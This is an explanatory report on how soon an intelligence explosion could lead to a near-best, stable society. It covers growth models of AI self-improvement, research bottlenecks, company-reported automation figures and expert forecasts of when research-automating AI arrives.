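# How soon after an intelligence explosion could society reach a near-optimal, stable state?

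## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, so capabilities rise very fast. The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he claimed that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early, and he expected such machines to design all later ones.

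Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's forecast but not his argument, because the argument doesn't include any dates.

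It also gives no speeds, which is a bigger gap. A machine that can design a better machine might take a week or ten years to do so, and the improvement might be large or negligible. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions this, and he recalls an expert panel that was dismissive of the idea. Good also predicted that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way".

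### A century in a decade

For a long time, people who took Good seriously expected one of two outcomes. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, wrote that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues against this all-or-nothing view. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, thinks that even with AI safely under control, the world would still face many hard decisions about who commands the AI, who owns resources in space, and what rights digital minds have. These decisions would come quickly, because AI that can do research would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less.

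To show what that would feel like, Forethought replays the century from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The first moon landing comes in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of a bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. (Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.)

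Compressing a century into a decade matters because people don't think, learn or negotiate faster when laboratories do, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. If everything sped up equally, the same history would simply happen faster. A fairer version of the thought experiment keeps the century at its normal length but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Good's argument was about what machines could do, but the difficulty with a century in a decade is whether people could decide well at that pace, and whether they could ever correct their bad decisions.

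### Four clocks

"How soon?" covers four different stretches of time, and people often quote an estimate of one as though it were an estimate of another.

There are four lengths of time to distinguish. The first is the time from today until the arrival of research-automating AI, which can do most research work. The second is take-off, the time from that AI to AI far beyond the best humans. The third is the time technology and industry need to turn this intelligence into medicines, machines and factories. The fourth is the time society needs to settle on a good order, which involves working out what "good" means and getting enough people to go along with it.

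The question involves several timescales, and knowing that one is short is little help in estimating the others. Take-off could be short but still decades away. William MacAskill, a philosopher who works with Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he took the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years quite seriously. He treated the very rapid rise in capabilities, and the technological change soon after it, as a separate idea. The timescale for technology and industry has two parts. Forethought expects a technology explosion (a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress) followed by an industrial explosion (rapid growth of physical production with little human labour). It expects the industrial explosion to start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

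The four periods also overlap, so adding their lengths together would overestimate the total. For example, new technology would start to appear before take-off had finished. Unlike the other three, the period of social change can't be estimated from the case for faster research. It could also end too early, if some group fixed a social order in place before anyone had worked out whether it was good.

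"Within a century" is ambiguous in the same way, since the hundred years can start today or when research-automating AI arrives. If it arrives in 2035, the two periods end in 2126 and 2135, and the difference hardly matters. If it arrives in 2090, counting from today leaves 36 years for everything else, while counting from arrival leaves the full hundred. Judging whether a century is enough therefore requires both counts. This report counts from today, October 2026, when forecasting the arrival date, and from arrival when estimating how long take-off, technology, industry, solving particular problems and society's settling will take.

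### Rich, near-best, permanent

Several words in the question sound like synonyms for "very good" and mean different things.

Technological maturity is a state in which nearly all technologies that are physically possible and useful exist. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes it as the point at which society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. Reaching it requires much more progress than compressing a century of progress into a decade, which would only bring a society to where it would otherwise have been a hundred years later. The term covers only what people are able to do, so a technologically mature civilisation could still be a horrible place.

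*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) measures how good a future is on a scale where extinction, with no morally valuable successor to humanity, scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of the futures humanity might get, ranked by how good they are and weighted by how likely they are, so there is only about a one in ten thousand chance that things turn out better. A future *F* has value *p* if a guarantee of *F* is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction. A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5, and a near-best future has a value of at least 0.9. This report uses "near-optimal" to mean near-best.

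The gambles make the scale stricter than it looks. Anyone who scores a future below 0.5 has to prefer a coin-flip between a best feasible future and extinction to the certainty of the future they scored, however pleasant life in it would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that it isn't intuitively obvious that many wonderful-sounding futures score so low. Scores also depend on the moral view used to rank futures, so the same future can score 0.8 on one view and almost nothing on another. A view that can't compare some outcomes at all gives no score.

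Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia": a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. This society is rich by any standard. But suppose its people own digital minds the way people now own software, that those minds greatly outnumber the humans, and that owning such a mind is wrong even when it enjoys its work. Then the society has a grave flaw that its citizens might never notice, and it may fall far short of near-best. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, thinks the gap between today's world and a common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible futures. On a more easygoing view, happy people living as they choose is most of what matters, so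 the utopia is already at least mostly-great.

If the same society then hands its constitution, including the ownership of minds, to an AI system that enforces it permanently, the society becomes stable but no better. A state is stable if a society that enters it will very probably stay in it, or close to it, for a very long time. Lock-in is the usual word for a state of affairs, good or bad, becoming that hard to reverse.

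The society in the example could instead free the digital minds and get everything else right, then lose it all to a coup eighty years later. It would be about as good as a society can be for those eighty years, but the scale ranks whole futures, and the very long bad stretch afterward would make this future a poor one. So a near-best future already needs the good state, or a good succession of states, to last.

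### Arriving and being on course

Because the scale covers whole futures, "reaching" a near-best one within a hundred years can't quite mean what it seems to mean.

The difficulty is worst for views on which value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. The affectable universe, the part that anything setting out from here could still influence, contains about 20 billion galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, on such a view, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, if nobody else would have used the other galaxies well. A ship that left today at almost the speed of light would have travelled about 100 light years by 2126, and the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across. Even with very capable AI, society will therefore not achieve the value of a best feasible future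 within a century.

Other views hold that value depends mainly on how people live on Earth and nearby. Time still matters on these views, though distance doesn't, because if civilisation lasts, nearly everyone who will ever live under the new order will live after the hundred years end.

Within a hundred years, society could get irreversibly on course for a near-best future. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the term "viatopia" for part of this idea: a society that is "on track" for a near-best future but hasn't reached it, even if nobody in it can yet describe that future. One proposal for such a state is the long reflection, a period in which a civilisation safe from catastrophe works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices.

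"Irreversibly" is a stronger requirement than "on track", and the two are in tension. Forethought's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes both keeping a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. But a society that keeps every option open also keeps the bad ones. To be irreversibly on track, it would have to close off the bad options and leave the good ones open, which requires somebody to be able to tell already, at least roughly, which are which.

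Society's course could be set early. In one essay, Forethought expects explosive technological development to produce many of the relevant inventions within years or decades, so the future might quite suddenly go from wide open to predictable. The essay also includes a personal guess, not based on a model, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. That would leave about two thirds of the variance unresolved in 2100, and some of the reduction would come from futures that settle into something bad.

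### The chain of conditions

Put together, the claim that an intelligence explosion could bring society to a near-optimal, lasting state within a century needs all of the following.

1. AI that improves AI has to keep producing large gains, quickly. The gains might shrink with each round until the process peters out.
2. Research-automating AI has to arrive early enough, and take-off has to be short enough. On the count from today, a late arrival could sink the claim without any help from the other conditions.
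3. Abundant research labour has to become actual technology, including in fields where somebody must wait for a slow experiment or a drug trial.
4. Industry has to grow fast enough to make the new things in quantity. Otherwise the world has a great many excellent designs.
5. The technology has to solve the problems people want solved. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that centuries of rising income have left poverty and conflict in place, so some problems may need more than invention.
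6. A near-best future has to be a target that society can hit. They think the target is narrow.
7. Enough people with power have to agree on such a future, or strike bargains that come close to it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) rates partial agreement combined with trade as the likeliest route, and only under the right conditions; an early lock-in could block it.
8. The resulting order has to last.

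Even if each of the eight conditions is likely, it can be unlikely that all of them hold. With an illustrative 90% chance for each condition, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all eight hold is 43%; at 80% each, it is 17%. The conditions also affect one another, sometimes helpfully. A slower take-off makes the deadline harder to meet but gives people longer to argue about what they want. Industrial growth may even be unnecessary on the "on course" reading, since a society might settle on a good order before it has built very much.

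Every condition on the list depends on survival. Good made his argument conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and if it isn't, the other conditions hardly matter. MacAskill puts the chance of avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment this century above 80%, but expects surviving futures to achieve, on average, less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. A few superb futures among many mediocre ones could produce that average. But if no surviving future is worse than extinction, an average of 10% means that the chance of a near-best future is at most about one in nine.

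## How AI that improves AI could speed up, and what would slow it

Good's argument leaves open how long each improvement takes and how large it is. Most recent mathematical work on the intelligence explosion starts from an equation that includes both. Economists had already developed it to study nearly the same question about human research, whether progress makes further progress easier or harder.

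### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research drives technology. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the version that people now apply to AI:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking it gets out of a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is how fast *A* improves. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is how productive a single researcher is.

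The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, then once software is four times better, it improves at half the percentage rate.

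While humans do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, labour is the computing power devoted to research, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With the computing power held fixed, that rate rises as *A* rises if λ is bigger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. In words: every improvement adds researchers and also makes the next improvement harder to find, and progress accelerates if the added researchers more than make up for the added difficulty. This is the software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms and training methods without needing more hardware.

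(Papers state the threshold in two ways, and confusingly use the letter *r* for both. Some require the ratio λ/β to be above 1, and others require the exponent 1+λ−β to be above 1. The condition is the same but the numbers differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.)

With those values, each doubling of *A* takes about 93% as long as the one before, so ten doublings take about 7.5 times as long as the first. With the values swapped, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and ten take about 13.9 times as long as the first. In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to a finite total, about 14.9 times the first doubling, at which point the formula makes *A* infinite. *A* always stays finite in the decelerating case. But over the first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, the decelerating case takes less than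 twice as long as the accelerating one.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is one recent estimate of how long software improvements already take to double the efficiency of AI training. The decelerating loop would still fit about 43 doublings into a century, a roughly ten-trillion-fold improvement, if nothing else stopped it. The sign of λ − β therefore matters a great deal for how long take-off lasts, but less for whether AI gets very far within a century, unless β is much bigger than λ. How far software can improve at all is the more important unknown for that second question.

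AI could do the work of millions of researchers from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. On an AI research benchmark with tasks of up to eight hours, a model used about 500,000 tokens per task. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million full-time researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do.

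The standard model adds researchers of the same ability, whereas Good was talking about cleverer ones. Ord points out that the model therefore describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out increases in intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

### Is λ bigger than β?

The best available estimates suggest that λ/β is above the threshold of 1, but it could well be lower. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic, rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated the ratio from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third is entirely above the threshold.

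Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. At that point, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1, since researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, β is about 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The change is modest, but it shows that the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β, while the ratio, which most of the debate is about, determines only whether progress accelerates.

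Even exact values would leave some slack. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, put the same averages into the equation and found that "doubles every 4.5 months" has several reasonable meanings in a process that is speeding up. Depending on the meaning, the formula reaches infinity after 11.5, 16.7 or 19 months. They also prove something awkward for anyone who wants an average date. If λ − β might be only barely above zero, the expected waiting time is infinite, even given that the explosion is certain to come eventually. (They stress that their dates are illustrations and not forecasts.)

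Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which can err in either direction. A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. In that case, λ/β would be lower if hardware stayed fixed. The estimates could also be too low, because most ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

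### The time each round takes

AI systems improve in rounds, although the standard model treats improvement as continuous. In each round, somebody designs a change, trains or adjusts a model, tests it, and uses the new model to develop the next change. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and he argues that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a definite date.

Ord argues that if every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite, however large the improvements are. To reach infinity by a definite date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who described a runner repeatedly covering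 half the remaining distance. Rounds lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the condition because they add up to one year, but rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit.

The only other requirement is that the improvements don't add up to a finite total. Both conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient. A loop that multiplies *A* by 2^A in every round never reaches infinity in finite time if its *n*th round lasts 1/n, whereas a loop that adds only 1/n in its *n*th round does if that round lasts 1/n^1.01. How fast the rounds shrink therefore matters far more than how much each one achieves.

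The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this kind in 1985. As Ord retells it, AI takes over doubling computer speeds, and every doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If nobody could design, build and install new computers in under three months, the first four doublings would go as before, but each later one would take three months.

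| Time since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2× | 2× |
| 3 years | 4× | 4× |
| 3.5 years | 8× | 8× |
| 3.75 years | 16× | 16× |
| 4 years | infinite | 32× |
| 5 years | | 512× |
| 10 years | | about 540 million× |

So with the floor, computer speed grows exponentially and very fast, but it never becomes infinite. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, computers would be 32 times faster after ten years. During the first three and three-quarter years, an observer couldn't tell from the speeds alone whether there was a floor.

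For software, training time is the most obvious possible limit on how quickly one generation of AI can follow another. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), considered AI that makes its successor slightly quicker to train, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. They didn't suggest that this could continue indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, though Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far that can go.

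Some loops are much quicker. AI can rewrite its own scaffold (the software around a model that feeds it instructions and tools) in seconds, whereas replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. But the quick loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower parts improve too. Li and colleagues confirm the general point in a different model, in which any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents the blow-up.

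Ord thinks an explosion would probably have several phases. While humans do the research, *A* grows at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get shorter, the growth rate becomes steady again, but far higher. Finally, the software approaches some limit and levels off.

AI progress can still be fast even if it isn't on course to become infinite at any date. For example, if monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability never becomes infinite but grows about 300-fold in the first year. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-paced AI progress every year. The vertical asymptote therefore hardly matters for society, and is mainly relevant to people who use the equation to work out dates.

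Extrapolations of accelerating growth have a precedent in world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data. As Li and colleagues recall, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is next month, and population will not have followed the curve.

A hyperbola was a reasonable curve to fit to population growth. The economist Michael Kremer later found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, the same sort of feedback people now propose for AI. But families became smaller, and growth slowed from about the 1960s. A hyperbola can describe a long stretch of history well and still give a worthless date for when growth becomes infinite, because that date depends entirely on the last stretch, where some other process has to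 take over. Ord defends hyperbolic models as useful for a while, and treats the date at which they reach infinity as a time before which they must fail.

### How far software can improve

If the explosion ends because software reaches a limit on its efficiency, that limit also caps how fast progress can become. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, software has to become about 360 times better before progress is ten times faster. If the most efficient possible software were only 100 times better than the starting software, progress would never be more than about six times faster, and the peak would be lower in practice because improvement would slow as software neared the limit.

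Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, and most are much lower than "perfect intelligence":

- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems.
- Intelligence may depend on resources. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it is slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
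- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power.
- Training data say little about many subjects, especially about knowledge that people can't put into words.
- Limitations of the first AI in the series may stall the whole climb before any of these matter.

So two explosions that begin from different systems might reach quite different ceilings. Reaching a higher ceiling may also require something other than more software research, such as new chip factories or new data. The time needed to build those factories or collect that data would then limit how fast AI improves.

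*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, is one of the few attempts to put a number on the software ceiling. It simulates many possible explosions with different values for the unknowns. The ceiling estimates came from interviews about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and other people then reviewed the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, the co-author responsible for these estimates called them "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty is much bigger than the range in the simulation. He took this as a reason to put more weight on really dramatic explosions, but the ceiling could also be lower than the simulated range, which would end the explosion earlier. Probably nobody knows the ceiling to within several factors of ten.

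### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Taken literally, the standard model implies that if a company goes from two thousand human researchers to twenty million AI ones, and λ is 0.6, progress becomes about 250 times faster overnight, which is absurd. Economists have tested such equations against growth of a few percent per year, so there is no particular reason to trust them here. The result is also doubtful because AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and the twenty million would have to share the same machines.

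Experiments take up a large part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models. If every discovery takes a fixed amount of thought and a fixed number of experiments, adding thinkers won't speed up discovery once every machine is busy.

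Better software also lets researchers run a given experiment with less compute. How much this helps depends on how large the experiments need to be. If researchers can keep learning from small models of a fixed capability, every efficiency gain lets them run more tests on the same chips, and the feedback loop can continue. But a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the compute saved by each efficiency gain goes into making experiments larger, and the number of experiments stays the same.

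The standard model can include experiments if *L* is replaced with L^(1−s) · X^s, where *X* is the number of experiments and *s* is their weight in research. If *X* grows along with *A*, the threshold doesn't change. If *X* stays constant, progress accelerates only when (1−s)λ is bigger than β. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, that requires *s* to be below about 0.28. A company that spends efficiently will spend on each input roughly in proportion to its weight, and another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at only about a third of the cost of developing models. That suggests a weight for computing well above 0.28. This is a rough calculation, because λ and β come from studies that counted only people. But it agrees with Chan and colleagues' reading of the main study of the subject, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which is that the limited data suggest software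 alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow with the frontier.

People who expect an explosion anyway reply that experiments don't have to grow that much. Researchers already use scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size, to predict how well large models will perform from tests on very small ones. Millions of AIs doing research could look for better prediction methods. They could also choose their experiments more carefully, move to approaches that need less computing, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. These replies are plausible but need to be tested.

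Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour and computing replace each other, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive, and the dispute still rests mostly on intuitions. For better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

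Computing power could also grow, because better AI earns money that can buy more chips. This feedback loop could keep progress accelerating where software improvements alone can't, but it would be slower because it requires building factories and power plants.

### The parts that AI doesn't speed up

Research consists of many tasks, and AI helps with some of them much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could cause progress to speed up and then stall. If training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if AI reduces the computing for that process to zero. Individual components also have limits. For example, a piece of code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

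They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, for example in making existing models run faster. A new architecture is harder to check, because someone has to train a large model to find out whether it works. The availability of data also makes progress uneven. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace, and that developers of AI for mathematics and coding have turned to letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research, where a program can test its own changes, much better than it suits biology.

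*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues more broadly that friction will slow AI self-improvement. It accepts that models will become central to their own development and that the consequences will be enormous, but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. It argues that as a company puts more AI agents and computing power into a problem, more of the work is duplicated and more effort is lost. In the standard model, λ would then fall as the number of agents grows, instead of staying constant.

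Checking results is one such loss. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many of them with proofs that a computer can verify. Li and colleagues report that the maintainers withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. That is a good record, but people still have to read, understand and use the remaining 719 before they lead to anything else, and a model can write manuscripts faster than people can do this.

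Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about tasks that are hard to automate. They cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which automation overcomes these bottlenecks if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

### What the companies report

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that make it, though almost all the figures on this come from the companies themselves or from their employees' impressions.

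| Measure | Reported value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues |
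| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | up about 8× from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, cited by Cunningham and colleagues |
| Workers' own estimates of how much more productive AI makes them | 1.4× to 2× in a survey of technical workers, about 4× at Anthropic | METR's survey and an Anthropic system card, cited by Cunningham and colleagues |
| Running time of AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 | OpenAI, cited by Li and colleagues |
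| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running coding AI | up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues |

These numbers show that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much faster AI improves as a result, which is what the loop depends on. An eightfold increase in lines of code could reflect more ideas, or just more tests and longer comments for the same ideas. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models did the rating behind the 26% figure. OpenAI's report cautioned that the company's computing power had grown over the same period and that people still steered the work. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, so whatever the agents contribute has not yet produced an obvious break in the trend. They also note that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest flagship model, still fails some research debugging tasks that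 experienced people can complete in hours or days. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its successor entirely by itself doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable.

Cunningham and colleagues make the most direct attempt to estimate the loop's strength from such reports. They multiply three numbers: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much effective research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and computing power don't grow.

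They use 1 for the link from effort to algorithms, because both have roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the link from algorithms to capability, which they measure on the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining link, from capability to research productivity, therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. The loop thus has about 60% of the strength it needs, and it appears to be getting stronger.

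That conclusion is fragile because it depends on uncertain estimates. The paper's survey of the evidence includes an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year instead of three. Changing only that number in the formula lowers the requirement from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% would already meet. If research effort is growing ninefold a year, which OpenAI's 100-fold increase makes more plausible, the requirement rises to about 31%. In a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also write that the productivity gains haven't reached the threshold yet, but they cite the same calculation, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

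Better measurements would help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Ord points out that whether growth heads for infinity depends on the loop's whole future course, so measuring its strength today can't settle the question. Acceleration is also hard to detect statistically. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish it from steady growth. If each improvement makes software 5% better, and the observer sees every one and accepts a 5% risk of error, their formula gives about 45 improvements when λ − β = 0.39. By then software would be about nine times better, and more than half of the time until the model's blow-up would have passed. Real observers see much less than the formula assumes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a measure modelled on an epidemic's reproduction number, similarly concludes that the loop can become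 self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without the loop being self-amplifying.

Even a confirmed acceleration might be narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, a skill that Cunningham and colleagues separate from the broader abilities the rest of the economy pays for. AI could become superhuman at making AI training cheaper, and improve at it faster and faster, while its ability to run a hospital or a building site improved at an ordinary pace because it lacked data on them.

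## When forecasters expect it, and how long they expect take-off to last

AI companies report that AI already does much of their research, but nobody has yet shown that this is accelerating progress. We still have only forecasts of when AI will take over most research and how long take-off will last after that. Few forecasters estimate both, and they rarely use the same milestones.

### The date of arrival

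The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, AI outperforms the best human coders in March 2027 and is superintelligent by December. Co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, though many people read the title as a prediction, and that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time they published. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its most likely year.

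The AI Futures Project's main milestone is now the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. An Automated Coder could arrive before AI that does most research, because people might still choose the experiments. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, then gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

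In the August update, the AI Futures Project also introduced a simple way to calculate when an Automated Coder will arrive. It uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimates uplift at 2 today, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and expects an Automated Coder when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If uplift today is only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, uplift minus 1 starts 25 times smaller, but the date moves only two years later, to spring 2030, provided that the doubling continues.

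Kokotajlo got nearly the same date by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and METR's measurements of coding ability, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the uncertain inputs to all three calculations himself. The group admits that it may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the actual date would be later if a government or company deliberately slowed development.

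METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its predicted date is a few years later than Kokotajlo's, but 99% automation of AI R&D is a more demanding milestone than automated coding.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

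The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters put the median at 2047. Because the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century, an expert who held exactly these median views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2116 that all human occupations could be fully automated. In a later round of the survey, the date for all tasks was 2042.

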